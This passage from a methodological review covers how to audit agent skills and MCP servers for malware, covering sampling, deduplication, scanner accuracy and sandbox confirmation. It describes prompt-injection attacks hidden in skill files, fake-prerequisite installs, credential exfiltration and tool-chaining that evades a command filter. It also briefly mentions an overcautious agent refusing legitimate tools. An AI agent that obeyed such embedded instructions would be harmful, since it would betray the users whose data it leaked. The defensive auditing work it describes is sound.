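The scanner's accuracy also depended on which packages it examined. At a 1% false alarm rate, earlier versions caught about 95% of the malware in a standard test set but only 69% in live data from PyPI. At the 10% setting, the scanner flagged only 2.9% of 1,596 releases of packages that a large company relied on. An auditor therefore cannot assume that an error rate measured on one group of packages will hold for another.

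Attackers' methods may be changing too. In Guo and colleagues' collection, 69% of 846 packages attacked during installation. Montaruli and colleagues found malicious code in setup.py in only 38% of the 92 packages they caught at the 0.1% setting, and suggested that attackers might be avoiding a file that scanners check closely. The two samples came from different searches, so they do not prove a shift, but a scanner that reads only setup.py would miss most of the malware in the second sample.

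### Self-spreading malware since 2025

In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud began spreading through npm. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm stole the developer's credentials and used them to infect other packages the developer maintained. GitHub, which owns npm, removed more than 500 compromised packages, according to its *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025). The worm exploited the same concentration of trust that Zimmermann and colleagues had measured.

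Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reports a later attack in May 2026 in which one compromised account published 639 malicious versions in an hour. A monthly audit could easily miss such an attack. The infected packages also had established names and real users, so a search for typosquatting would not have found them. It could still help to flag packages whose new versions suddenly gain network access or the ability to start other programs, as Duan and colleagues did.

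In August 2026, attackers took over the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a popular storage library, and released a similar worm called ChainDrop. The infected versions had valid provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built. The record was accurate because the attackers had added their code to the real project before building it. An auditor who treated valid provenance as proof of safety would have approved these versions.

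Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reported more than 430 compromised packages. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, published the same day, gave a figure three times as high, although both articles relied on the security company Aikido. One count may be more recent, or the higher one may include several versions of the same package.

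The two billion installs are the packages' normal monthly totals, which include clean versions, so they don't measure the number of infections. More than 80% of them come from keyv and two related packages, flat-cache and file-entry-cache. Because file-entry-cache depends on flat-cache, a single installation can count twice.

Automated attacks also inflate the totals in malware databases. Montaruli and colleagues cite a count by the company Sonatype of 512,847 new malicious packages in 2024. Muncaster reported in November 2025 that a single worm, IndonesianFoods, had published 44,000 packages on npm.

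The lists of known malware have nevertheless become more useful to developers. GitHub has extended its malware warnings from npm to seven other registries, including PyPI and RubyGems (Cyber Security News, *GitHub Expands Supply Chain Malware Detection From npm to 8 Package Registries*, 2026). It can now warn developers in these registries when they use a package that somebody has already identified as malicious.

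GitHub also changed how packages enter npm. Since May 2026, maintainers have been able to require a person to approve each release with a second form of identification, which would stop a worm that had only stolen publishing credentials. GitHub notes that this protection is optional. In July, npm began scanning every new package before anyone could install it, which usually delays availability by about five minutes. The system can publish a package, block it or hold it for human review, according to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026).

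Vu and colleagues thought false alarms mattered most for blocking scanners like this one, but GitHub's announcement gives no error rates. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* welcomed the change but argued that GitHub's existing technology let hundreds of malicious packages a day stay online. In September 2026, four packages containing the worm from the May attack passed the new scan. Security companies had published the worm's digital fingerprint months earlier, so even a simple comparison with known malware should have caught it.

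## Deciding what to count and collecting the extensions

An auditor could count the npm attack of May 2026 as 639 malicious versions, as a smaller number of malicious packages, or as one attack. Auditors of AI assistant extensions face the same choice, and they have to make it before collecting anything because it determines what they download and what their percentage will mean.

### Skills, repositories and publishers

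A GitHub repository often holds several agent skills. Holzbauer and colleagues measured how much this matters on Skills.sh, a registry that indexes skills on GitHub. They counted a skill as flagged if at least one of the registry's scanners flagged it, and a repository as flagged if it held at least one flagged skill.

| Group on Skills.sh | Flagged skills | Flagged repositories |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12,004 of 62,219 (19.3%) | 3,878 of 8,451 (45.9%) |
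| Repositories with over 1,000 stars from GitHub users | 1,656 of 7,725 (21.4%) | 268 of 528 (50.8%) |
| Skills with over 1,000 installs, and the repositories holding them | 122 of 755 (16.2%) | 105 of 171 (61.4%) |

The repository rate is higher because a repository with more skills gives the scanners more chances to raise a flag. If every skill had an independent 19.3% chance of being flagged, the chance of a repository having at least one flagged skill would be 19% with one skill, 66% with five and 88% with ten. The repositories averaged 7.4 skills, which would give a rate of 79% if they were all the same size. The real rate is lower, probably because many repositories hold only one or two skills and because flagged skills tend to be in the same repositories.

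The choice of unit can reverse a comparison. Skills with more than 1,000 installs were flagged less often than average, but the repositories that held them were flagged more often. The skill rate is more useful to someone who installs one skill at a time, and the repository rate to someone who copies everything a project offers.

Counting publishers raises the figure further. Liu, Wang and colleagues flagged 26.1% of skills, but 2,891 of the 4,530 authors (63.8%) had at least one flagged skill. They also list 3,847 authors with at least one unflagged skill, so 2,208 authors must have had both kinds and 683 (15%) had only flagged skills. The share of authors who publish vulnerable skills is therefore 64% or 15%, depending on whether an author counts after one flagged skill or only if all their skills are flagged.

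Liu, Wang and colleagues concluded from the 64% that the problem was widespread carelessness, not a few bad actors. That figure is weak evidence for this, because the average author had about seven skills in the audit, so random false alarms alone would have flagged many authors. The 87 highest-risk skills are better evidence, since they came from 71 authors.

### Versions and tools

Skills also change over time. An attacker might publish a malicious version 1.0, then replace it with a clean version 1.1 after a complaint. An auditor who downloads only the latest version will miss the attack. Counting every version would catch it but give more weight to frequently updated skills, as in Chen's audit of browser extensions. An auditor can avoid both problems by counting each skill once and calling it malicious if any version published during a stated period was malicious.

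MCP servers raise a similar question about what to count, because one server can offer many tools. In *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) examined whether 6,137 servers checked who was calling before running a sensitive tool. They traced each tool call through the server's code but reported their main result by server, finding that 2,846 (46.4%) skipped the check or reused permission that an earlier caller had obtained. A server with more tools has more chances to fail this test. The share of servers helps a user decide whether to connect to one, but the share of tools would better show how common the mistake is.

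### One attacker with hundreds of skills

Malicious skills often come in large groups. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, collected 703 malicious skills that attackers had published on ClawHub, and two researchers read each one to confirm it was malicious. The skills came from 50 accounts. Two accounts had published 569 of them (81%), and the other 48 averaged fewer than three each. In 607 of the skills, the attacker told the user or the agent to install a fake prerequisite, a harmful program that the skill supposedly needed. One campaign to steal cryptocurrency accounted for 247 skills.

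The team's search method may exaggerate this concentration. They started from public reports of malicious skills, then looked for others by the same accounts. This would find most of a large campaign but could miss a lone attacker whom nobody had reported. For the same reason, dividing the 703 by the size of ClawHub would not give a prevalence figure.

Guo, Jia and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 157 malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues had confirmed. A single upload accounted for 86 of them, nearly identical skills that impersonated brands such as Spotify and DocuSign. Counting that upload once would leave 72 cases. But dividing 72 by the 98,380 skills in that audit would be misleading, because honest developers also publish groups of near-identical skills, which would have to be counted the same way.

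Clustering also makes a sample less informative. If a sample of *n* skills comes from publishers with *m* skills each, it carries about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent skills. Here *ρ* measures how similar a publisher's skills are, from 0 if they are no more alike than skills by different publishers to 1 if each publisher's skills are all malicious or all harmless.

Suppose a sample contains 1,000 skills, ten from each of 100 publishers, and 5% of them are malicious. If *ρ* is 0, the 95% margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points. If *ρ* is 0.3, the sample gives the same precision as 270 independent skills, and the margin is 2.6 points. If *ρ* is 1, it gives the same precision as 100, and the margin is 4.3 points.

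Pandey and colleagues studied 6,309 listings from 2,392 publishers, of which 5.4% of listings were suspicious or malicious. One publisher had 266 listings, or 4.2% of the sample, so a single judgement about its skills could change the overall rate by up to 4.2 percentage points. They warn that a margin of error calculated as if the listings were independent would be too narrow, and they give none for their overall rates.

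### What a skill can do and what its author intends

Auditors also have to choose which property to count. Pandey and colleagues gave each listing both a verdict on intent and an exposure score, which rates how serious the consequences of its capabilities could be.

Half of all listings could apparently run shell commands, 31% could send data over the network, and 13% could read credentials. The next table compares exposure with judged intent.

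| Verdict | Low exposure | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 3,658 | 1,007 | 745 | 561 |
| Suspicious | 0 | 23 | 75 | 34 |
| Malicious | 0 | 0 | 52 | 154 |

An auditor who treated high or critical exposure as a sign of malice would flag 1,621 listings. If the verdicts are right, these would include 315 of the 338 suspicious or malicious listings (93% recall), and the other 1,306 would be false alarms (19% precision).

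The verdicts come from a scanner built by the company where several of the authors work, and human reviewers had not finished checking the flagged listings. Both the exposure scores and the verdicts depend on the same language model's reading of the files. If the model interprets a listing's files as malicious, it may also rate the listing's exposure higher, which could partly explain why no suspicious or malicious listing had low exposure.

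Which registry looks worse depends on what is counted. By a broad measure of exposure, 65.6% of ClawHub listings carried risk, compared with 39.0% on skillsmp.com. By a broad measure of malicious intent, skillsmp.com had the higher rate, at 6.6% compared with 3.6%. Skillsmp.com has more skills that contain only written guidance, such as style guides, which may explain part of the difference in exposure.

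### Getting a complete list

Few registries offer a full list to download, so auditors usually have to compile one. Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 27,365 skills from skills.rest through an interface that returned 60 at a time, which takes at least 457 requests. A list can change while a program is reading it page by page. If somebody deletes a skill from page 1 after the program has read that page, the first skill on page 2 moves up to page 1 and the program misses it. A second pass can find skills missed this way.

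For skillsmp.com, the team instead used the search function to look up each letter from a to z and each digit from 0 to 9, then combined the results and found 15,082 skills. This method can miss names that begin with other characters, such as Chinese ones, and it can miss more if the site limits the number of results per search. Pandey and colleagues note that another crawl a month later found 73,193. The registry was growing quickly, but some of the increase may be skills that the December search missed.

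When Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected entries for *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, several catalogues of MCP servers limited the number of results or requests, and some used tests to block automated visitors. The team spread its requests over several internet addresses and varied the search words, which yielded 18% more entries than a simpler crawler would have found.

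Auditors can compare their count with the registry's total. Holzbauer and colleagues report catalogue sizes for three registries on 9 March 2026, each 9% to 10% larger than the number of skills they indexed. The registries may have grown between the two counts, or the crawler may have missed some listings. A registry total from the day of the crawl would help show which.

How a registry builds its index also affects which extensions an audit can collect from it. Skills.sh adds a skill automatically when somebody installs it using the registry's command-line tool with usage reporting on. A skill that nobody has installed this way does not appear, so even a complete copy of the index would leave out many unused skills.

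Some auditors examine a sample because checking every skill would cost too much. Pandey and colleagues sampled from popularity bands, based on stars on skillsmp.com and downloads on ClawHub. On ClawHub, the rate of threats was 4.6% in the least downloaded band and 2.0% in the most downloaded one, so the combined rate depends on how many listings came from each band. The combined rate fell from 6.3% to 3.6% when the team enlarged its ClawHub sample from 862 listings to 2,362. To estimate the rate for the whole registry, an auditor would have to weight each band by its share of the registry.

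### Following links and merging registries

ClawHub hosts the skills it lists, so Holzbauer and colleagues could download all of them. Skills.sh and a third registry, SkillsDirectory, mostly point to GitHub, where the files may have moved or disappeared. The team also searched public records of GitHub activity for repositories likely to contain skills, copied those repositories and looked in them for SKILL.md files.

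| Source | Listed | Downloaded | Added after removing duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | 16,755 | 16,755 | 16,755 |
| SkillsDirectory | 32,896 | 17,611 | 17,611 |
| Skills.sh | 79,735 | 125,928 | 112,231 |
| GitHub search | 142,824 | 136,095 | 91,583 |
| Total | | 296,389 | 238,180 |

Merging the four sources removed 58,209 duplicates, about a fifth of the downloads. The last column depends on the order in which the team merged the sources. GitHub came last and contributed 91,583 new skills, but it would have contributed more if it had come first.

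The team found that 21,800 listed skills were no longer in the repositories the registries pointed to. The skills that Skills.sh listed were gone from 3,991 repositories, and 188 repositories had become private. The largest loss from SkillsDirectory came from the team's decision to leave out one collection of 13,304 skills, or 40% of that registry's index, rather than from deletion.

The Skills.sh row shows more downloads than listings because the team took every skill it found in the linked repositories. It could retrieve only 55,366 of the 79,735 listed skills, but it found 77,456 others in the same repositories. Developers may have written these extra skills, and many from the GitHub search, for their own projects and never meant to distribute them. The 238,180 skills are therefore a good basis for studying public skill files in general, but less suitable for estimating what a user of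 one registry is likely to encounter.

### How cleaning the data changes the result

Liu, Wang and colleagues dropped 11,315 of their 42,447 skills. They lost 7,353 because the repositories had vanished, and removed the other 3,962 with filters for duplicates, language and a minimum length of ten lines. Each of these filters can raise or lower the final percentage.

Both audits found duplicates by comparing hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, but changing a single character changes it. Exact copies of an honest skill on several registries are therefore counted once, while an attacker's copies are counted separately if each has a different name. Suppose an attacker published 50 of a collection's 1,000 listings with small variations, and 300 of the 950 honest listings are exact copies of others. Removing the duplicates leaves 700 listings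 and raises the attacker's share from 5% to about 7%.

| How the auditor counts | Malicious | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every listing | 50 | 1,000 | 5.0% |
| After removing exact copies | 50 | 700 | 7.1% |
| After grouping near-identical skills | 1 | 651 | 0.15% |

Each of the three figures is correct for the unit it counts. The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because exact copies uploaded by an attacker will count as a single entry.

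Liu, Wang and colleagues filtered the scripts inside the skills much more heavily, from 54,980 to 3,574. Most of the scripts they removed were duplicates, but they also dropped 12,337 as common templates, such as standard setup.py files. Malicious Python packages have often hidden their code in setup.py, so an auditor should drop only files that exactly match a known harmless template.

A length filter mainly removes unfinished skills, which seldom contain anything a scanner would flag, so it tends to raise the share of vulnerable skills. Liu, Wang and colleagues tried limits between 5 and 20 lines, and the share stayed between 24.9% and 27.3%. Even so, a ten-line limit could remove some malicious skills and make malware look rarer. Some of the malicious skills that Guo, Jia and colleagues collected had only a short file that named a fake package to install.

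The effect of excluding skills in other languages is harder to predict, because it depends on whether attackers prefer to target speakers of those languages. The simplest solution is to limit the conclusion to English-language skills.

### Skills that disappeared before the audit

Survivorship bias arises when auditors can examine only the skills that remain and the missing ones differ from them. The 7,353 vanished skills probably included a larger share of malware than those that remained, but many may have disappeared simply because developers often rename, reorganise or delete their projects.

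An auditor can calculate how much the missing skills could change the measured rate. Liu, Wang and colleagues found patterns that strongly suggested malice in 1,619 of 31,132 skills (5.2%). Adding the missing skills brings the total to 38,485, assuming they would all have passed the other filters. The rate would be 4.2% if none of the missing skills had such patterns, 6.2% if they had them twice as often as the rest, and 23.3% if all of them did. The extremes are unlikely, but the range is wide because the surviving files provide little information about the missing ones.

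The same problem can go unnoticed when a registry hosts its own files. Holzbauer and colleagues retrieved everything on ClawHub's list, but that list would not include skills ClawHub had already removed, so a 100% download rate does not mean the collection is complete.

Some removed skills can be recovered from the saved history of their repositories. Guo, Jia and colleagues used this history to rebuild each earlier version of the reported skills, then compared these versions with the original reports to make sure they had the malicious version and not a later repair. This method works only if the history still exists and somebody has reported the skill, so it misses malware that disappeared unnoticed. Repeated snapshots of a registry can capture more of that malware.

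An audit of what users can install today should leave out vanished skills, but an audit of how often attackers upload malicious skills should include them, as Google did when it counted all submissions to the Chrome Web Store.

### When a catalogue overstates what is available

Large catalogues can contain many projects that are not useful to install. In the summer of 2025, Guo, Hao and colleagues collected 16,950 distinct MCP servers from six catalogues and judged 8,060 (48%) valid. They excluded empty projects, untouched copies of other projects, unmodified templates and projects with no update for over a year. In one catalogue, MCP Market, 3,765 of 14,280 servers (26%) were valid.

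If 400 of the valid servers had a security flaw and none of the excluded ones did, the rate would be 5.0% of valid servers but only 2.4% of all listed servers. An auditor who includes thousands of empty projects can therefore make an ecosystem look safer than it is.

The team classified servers as "valid" by applying rules to project files and activity records, and did not start each one to see whether it ran. A recently updated server might be broken, and a small, finished one might still work perfectly after a year without changes. The rules could also exclude a remote server whose operator keeps its code private. An abandoned server can still matter to a security audit because people may keep using it after its developer stops fixing mistakes.

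Guo, Hao and colleagues also seem to have filtered unevenly. They report that 21.9% of the valid servers had been inactive for more than a year, although their rule should have removed such projects.

Merging the catalogues was difficult too. Many entries lacked a GitHub address or misspelled it, so the team also compared names, descriptions, authors and licences, and checked doubtful matches by hand. The reported figures are not quite consistent. The six catalogues had 19,346 valid listings for the 8,060 servers, or 2.4 listings per server. But the team also reports that 41.9% of projects appeared in more than one catalogue and 6.9% in four or more, which works out to at most 2.05 catalogues per project on average. Some catalogues may have listed the same server twice, or the team may have matched entries differently for the two calculations.

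### A checklist for the sampling frame

Auditors can prevent much of this confusion by writing down the sampling frame before they scan anything and adding the counts as they go. The written frame should answer these questions:

1. What is one unit, and which versions of it count? An example is "one folder with a SKILL.md file, in the latest version on the day of collection".
2. What property is the audit counting: malicious intent, an exploitable mistake or a powerful capability?
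3. Which population should the percentage describe: everything uploaded, everything listed, everything that a user can install, or only the extensions that people use?
4. Which registries does the audit cover, and on what dates did collection begin and end?
5. How did the crawler list the entries, what limits did it meet, and how many entries did each registry claim to have that day?
6. Did the auditors collect only the listed files, or also others in the same repositories?
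7. How many entries did each step remove, in what order, and how many were missing because of the auditors' own choices?
8. What counts as a duplicate, which copy did the auditors keep, and how many copies did each kept extension have?
9. How does the result change when the auditors relax each filter?
10. How many extensions had disappeared, and what would the result be if all or none of them had the property?
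11. How many publishers are there, how many extensions does the largest one have, and which extensions appear to belong to the same campaign?
12. If the audit used a sample, what chance did each extension have of selection?

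## Detecting and confirming problems when the files can be read

Auditors seldom have time to read every extension they collect. In the audit by Liu, Wang and colleagues, the researchers who labelled skills by hand spent 15 to 30 minutes on each one. At that pace, one person working full time would need four to eight years to read all 31,132 skills in the audit. Auditors therefore run quick tests on every extension and slower tests on the suspicious ones, and read only the few that remain.

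Static analysis is the fastest test, and for agent skills it mostly means searching the files for suspicious patterns. A language model is slower but can judge what an agent is being told to do. Running an extension in a sandbox is slower still, but it can show what the extension actually does. Human review is the slowest, but auditors usually need it to tell an attack from a legitimate tool that does similar things.

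Later tests examine only the extensions that the first test flags, so they can't catch malicious ones it misses. If the first test flags 80% of the malicious extensions and the later tests confirm 70% of those, the audit finds 56% of the total. Auditors therefore tend to make the first test broad and rely on the later ones to remove false alarms.

### How SkillScan reads a skill

SkillScan, the detector that Liu, Wang and colleagues built, reads skills without running them. It looks for 14 patterns. Four are instructions that manipulate the agent, four are ways of sending out data, three are kinds of excessive access, and three are risks from outside code, such as packages without a fixed version.

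SkillScan first runs two detectors on every skill. One matches text patterns, such as a command that downloads a script and immediately runs it. The other uses ten scanners from LLM Guard, an open-source toolkit, to look for problems such as exposed passwords, invisible characters and manipulative language. A skill becomes a candidate if either detector flags it.

Of the 12,847 candidates, the pattern matcher alone flagged 11,575, LLM Guard alone flagged 1,144, and both flagged 128. If the two tools had flagged skills at random at these rates, they would have agreed on about 478. They were therefore flagging different kinds of skill, as the team intended, but the small overlap does not show that either tool's flags were correct.

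SkillScan then gives each candidate to a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which reads the whole skill and returns a verdict with a confidence between 0 and 1. SkillScan flags the skill if the model classifies it as vulnerable with a confidence of at least 0.6, but a verdict of harmless replaces the pattern matcher's result only at 0.8 or higher. For example, if a pattern matches a script that reads a password and the model classifies the script as harmless with a confidence of 0.7, the pattern match stands.

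The team chose this rule because it preferred false alarms to missed vulnerabilities, which tends to raise the count.

SkillScan flagged 8,126 skills in the end and set aside another 1,203 as uncertain. Reviewers read 50 of the uncertain skills and judged 22 vulnerable. In a test on 200 skills, the model also changed its verdict on 22 at least once when the team reran it or reworded its prompt.

### The 200 hand-labelled skills

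A detector usually scores better on the examples its makers used to build it than on new ones, so Liu, Wang and colleagues drew three separate samples. They read 500 skills to work out the patterns, tuned the rules on another 300, and tested the detector on the last 200, which they collected after finalizing the patterns.

Two security researchers labelled the 200 skills independently, without seeing SkillScan's results, and settled their disagreements with a third researcher's help. The table compares their final labels with SkillScan's verdicts.

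| | Labelled vulnerable | Labelled harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 52 | 8 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 129 | 140 |
| Total | 63 | 137 | 200 |

This gives a precision of 86.7%, a recall of 82.5% and a specificity of 94.2%. Recall may be slightly too high because the team deliberately oversampled flagged skills, which made up 30% of the sample but 26.1% of the whole collection. Reweighting the sample to match the collection lowers recall to about 80%.

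In the sample, the static patterns alone had a recall of about 91% and a precision of about 71%. With the language model added, the scan raised roughly 15 fewer false alarms but missed about five more vulnerable skills. Of the eight skills still wrongly flagged, four were security tools that have to read sensitive files, two made ordinary web requests, and two only showed dangerous code as an example in their documentation.

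The labels are less certain than they appear in the table. The team reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 for whether a skill was vulnerable. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. But the two researchers disagreed on 34 of the 200 skills. If all 34 disagreements were about whether the skill was vulnerable, kappa would be only about 0.6, though some may have been about the type of vulnerability.

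General code scanners are a poor substitute for a detector written for skills. On a set of 100 skills, Bandit, Semgrep and Snyk Code each caught between 58% and 68% of the vulnerable ones, while SkillScan caught 82%. None of the three general scanners found any of the manipulative instructions. This gap is serious because agents typically receive a skill's text as if the user had written it (Zhang, 2026, *SkillsMetric*). A harmful sentence in SKILL.md then carries the same authority as a request from the user.

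### One label for malice and carelessness

SkillScan's "vulnerable" label covers malicious, careless and merely dangerous patterns. Each pattern also has a fixed severity, and a skill gets the severity of its worst pattern. Nearly half of the flagged skills (3,985 of 8,126) had only low-severity patterns, such as packages without a fixed version or requests for more access than the skill needed.

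Even the high-severity patterns, which the team says strongly suggest malice or an immediate risk, can be innocent. An honest skill could contain a script that reads saved Google login tokens or instructions to download and run a developer tool's installer, both of which the paper gives as examples of high-severity patterns.

The team also read the 87 highest-risk skills by hand and found clear signs of malice in 23 of them, or 0.07% of all skills scanned. By comparison, the scan flagged 26.1% of skills as vulnerable, and 5.2% had a high-severity pattern. The 0.07% figure is a minimum, because the team checked only a small share of the other flagged skills for intent. In a separate review of 60 flagged security-testing skills, the team found warning signs such as hidden data transfers or deceptive descriptions in about 32%.

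In a small pilot, the team ran 25 skills that SkillScan had flagged as high severity with high confidence. Eighteen behaved as predicted, four gave unclear results, and three were false alarms, all security-testing tools. These were the strongest cases, so the 72% success rate is weak evidence about the other flagged skills. The test also confirmed behaviour more than intent, since it counted reading credentials and contacting a flagged address, which some legitimate tools also do.

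### Running the suspicious skills

Liu, Chen and colleagues searched all 98,380 skills for 14 patterns much like SkillScan's and used the language model GPT-5.2 to look for manipulative instructions. This left 4,287 candidates. They ran every one because they wanted to count only deliberate attacks.

The team put each candidate skill in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and a monitored network connection. The containers held decoy credentials, fake keys that look real but grant no access. A legitimate skill has little reason to send such a key to an unknown server, so a decoy in the outgoing traffic is strong evidence of theft. Decoys serve the same purpose as the trigger pages in browser extension audits.

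The team ran each skill through its documented commands and with requests that GPT-5.2 wrote to fit the skill's description. It ran each skill three to five times with different inputs and a 60-second time limit. In 762 cases the monitoring recorded at least one warning sign: the skill sent out a decoy, contacted an undocumented address, unpacked hidden code or unexpectedly sought administrator rights.

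Two of the researchers then independently reviewed all 762 skills. They read the logs and the code, compared each skill's behavior with its documentation, and rated their confidence from 1 (uncertain) to 3 (definite). A skill counted as malicious only if both researchers judged it malicious with a confidence of at least 2.

| Stage | Skills remaining | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 98,380 | |
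| Matched a suspicious pattern | 4,287 | 4.4% |
| Showed a warning sign when run | 762 | 17.8% |
| Confirmed by both reviewers | 157 | 20.6% |

Most of the 605 skills the reviewers rejected were harmless tools whose behavior resembles an attack, such as password managers and security testing programs. A sandbox can record that a program read a key, but the reviewers had to work out why it did so.

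The 157 cases rest on much stronger evidence than a SkillScan flag, but the reported accuracy of the method is less convincing. The team reports 99.6% precision on a test of 150 malicious and 150 benign skills. The malicious skills came from the 157 the method had already confirmed, and the benign ones from skills that had matched no pattern. The test therefore left out the ambiguous skills, where mistakes are most likely. The figures for the reviewers' agreement are also hard to reconcile, because the reported 94.5% agreement would mean about 42 disagreements among 762 skills, but the paper mentions only nine.

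The team ran only a small sample of the other 94,093 skills, and this sample supplied the benign half of the accuracy test. Pandey and colleagues point out that both this study and SkillScope, another audit, used execution only to check candidates from an earlier stage. Machine time is probably not the main obstacle to running every skill, since 64 containers working at once could give each of the 98,380 skills three to five one-minute runs in three to six days. Having people interpret the results is harder.

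### What a sandbox run can miss

A 60-second run will usually miss code that waits for a certain condition, as some malicious packages do. It will also miss attacks in which the skill stores something in one conversation and uses it in a later one.

To see how much they had missed, Liu, Chen and colleagues read 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed. They classified 93.2% as containing dormant triggers that the test had not activated, 4.9% as legitimate security tools, and 1.9% as attacks that needed more than one session. If the 1.9% rate held for all 4,130, the study would have missed about 78 such attacks, half as many as the attacks it confirmed.

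The 93.2% is much harder to interpret. The paper's main text uses the term "dormant triggers", while an appendix calls the same skills "dormant malware". If all of them were malware, the collection would contain about 4,100 malicious skills instead of 157. This is hard to believe, because the search patterns also match ordinary code, such as a script that runs a command. The paper shows no evidence of malicious intent for these skills, so the safest conclusion is that the sandbox could not settle most of the cases sent to it.

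When an agent follows a hidden instruction inconsistently, an auditor may need many runs to detect it. If the agent obeys in 20% of runs, an auditor who does five independent runs has a 33% chance of missing the instruction, and would need 14 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

An agent may also notice the instruction and refuse to follow it. Auditors classify these refusals differently. Guo, Jia and colleagues count a refusal as a positive result because it shows that the skill contains something a careful agent objects to. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) counts it as inconclusive, along with runs that time out or never reach the suspicious passage. Counting refusals as positive works well for Guo, Jia and colleagues because they already know what attack each test skill should contain. In an audit of unknown skills, the same rule could classify a legitimate security tool as malicious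 because an overcautious agent declined to use it.

When an agent reports that it refused an instruction, such as one to send a password, *The Devil Wears Markdown* checks whether the instruction appears in the skill's own files, since the agent may have introduced the idea itself. The study treats the agent's report as one piece of evidence and does not accept a clean run as proof that a skill is harmless.

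*From Instructions to Exploits* also uses different decoys in every run, so an auditor who finds a leaked decoy can tell which skill leaked it and when. It bases its verdicts on recorded events, such as a file being opened or a message leaving the machine, rather than on a language model's assessment of the log.

The results also depend on which model runs the skills. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) calls a skill malicious only if the log contains a harmful action that the researchers can trace to the skill. This standard is demanding, but the study ran the skills with GPT-3.5-turbo, a much older and weaker model than those in use in 2026. A newer agent might carry out an attack that this one failed to complete, or refuse one that it followed. The study also ran only skills that both its own first stage and an outside scanner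 had flagged, so it could not confirm an attack that either had missed.

Sandbox results can also be hard to repeat. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MALSKILLS*, tried to obtain the 157 skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues had confirmed, but recovered only 57 because most of the repositories were gone. When they ran the published detection software on those 57, it detected six. They do not explain the drop, but the attackers' servers may have shut down or the files may have changed. The original findings could still be correct, but later researchers need the saved files and logs to check them.

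### Flaws that arise between tools

Some MCP servers are unsafe only because of how their tools work together. For example, a server might have one tool that saves text to a file and another that runs commands but rejects dangerous ones. Somebody could use the first tool to save a forbidden command in a file, then use the second to run the file. Ordinary static analysis misses this because it follows calls from one function to another, and neither tool calls the other. They are connected only when an agent uses them in sequence.

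Zha, Li and colleagues (*Agent Smith in Action*, 2026) built SCAN-MCP to find such flaws and applied it to 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools. They assumed the servers' developers were honest, so the audit looked for vulnerable servers, not malicious ones.

SCAN-MCP first finds the code behind each tool. A language model then describes the tool's inputs and what it can affect. For every ordered pair of tools (90 pairs on a server with ten tools), the model also classifies whether the first could supply something the second uses. SCAN-MCP then applies fixed rules to keep only chains of up to four tools that begin with input an attacker could control and end in a potentially harmful action.

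The study separates its results into three levels of assurance:

1. A candidate has passed these automatic checks.
2. A reported finding also has a set of attack steps and a predicted effect, such as a new file appearing, both written by the language model.
3. A confirmed finding is one where a person has followed the steps on an isolated machine and seen the predicted effect.

SCAN-MCP reported 27,123 findings, of which 8,422 involved more than one tool. The team checked all 150 reports from a random sample of 100 servers and confirmed 124 (83%). They confirmed 105 of the 130 reports about single tools and 19 of the 20 about chains of tools. Some of the 26 unconfirmed reports may also be correct, because the team could not always get the accounts or services a server needed.

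The researchers also ran the last tool in each of the 19 confirmed chains by itself. It never produced the predicted effect, so testing these tools one at a time would probably have missed all 19 flaws. One chain involved a popular server that controls a web browser. An agent could visit an attacker's page, click its upload button and send the attacker a private file from the user's computer. The server's developers at first said the problem was outside their security policy, but they fixed it about two weeks later.

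The sample does not support an estimate of about 22,400 real flaws, which comes from multiplying 27,123 by 83%. The sampled servers averaged 1.5 reports each, compared with 2.7 for the whole collection. Servers with at least 50 tools produced 31% of all chain reports but none of those in the sample. Several reports can also describe the same underlying mistake.

SCAN-MCP's filters removed 325 unconfirmed reports but also discarded 44 real flaws, about a quarter of those the team confirmed. Without the filters, the system produced 519 reports for the same 100 servers, and the team confirmed 168 of them. With the filters, it produced 150 reports, of which 124 were confirmed. AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner from the technology company Tencent, found 43 confirmed flaws that SCAN-MCP and the other tools missed.

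### Connecting evidence across files

An attack can also be split across several files in one skill. Wang and colleagues describe a skill presented as a tool for diagnosing connection problems. SKILL.md instructs the agent to prepare a folder of diagnostic information, a configuration file adds the user's cloud credentials to that folder, and a script uploads it. A scanner that examines each file separately may treat each step as routine troubleshooting.

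The detector MalSkills lists the sensitive operations in all of a skill's files, such as reading a credential or sending data, and traces whether data from one operation reaches another. It then compares the resulting map with known attack patterns and asks a language model whether the whole sequence makes sense for the skill's stated purpose.

On a test set of 100 malicious and 100 benign skills, MalSkills caught 92 of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 5 of the benign ones. Without the language model's final judgement, it wrongly flagged 49. Across five models, it caught between 70 and 95 malicious skills and wrongly flagged between 5 and 24 benign ones, so an audit that leaves out the name and version of its model is difficult to interpret.

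Wang and colleagues then used MalSkills to scan 150,108 skills from seven registries, and it flagged 620. Two researchers read each flagged skill, and a third settled disagreements. They confirmed 400 as malicious (65%) and reported them to the registries, which had not yet replied when the paper appeared. The confirmed share varied widely by registry. Reviewers confirmed 230 of the 252 flagged skills on ClawHub (91%) but only 25 of the 97 on Skills Directory (26%).

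The test set's rate of five false alarms per 100 benign skills would mean about 7,500 in a collection of this size, but reviewers rejected only 220 flags. One possible explanation is that the benign test skills, which were popular ones from ClawHub, do more complicated things than the average skill.

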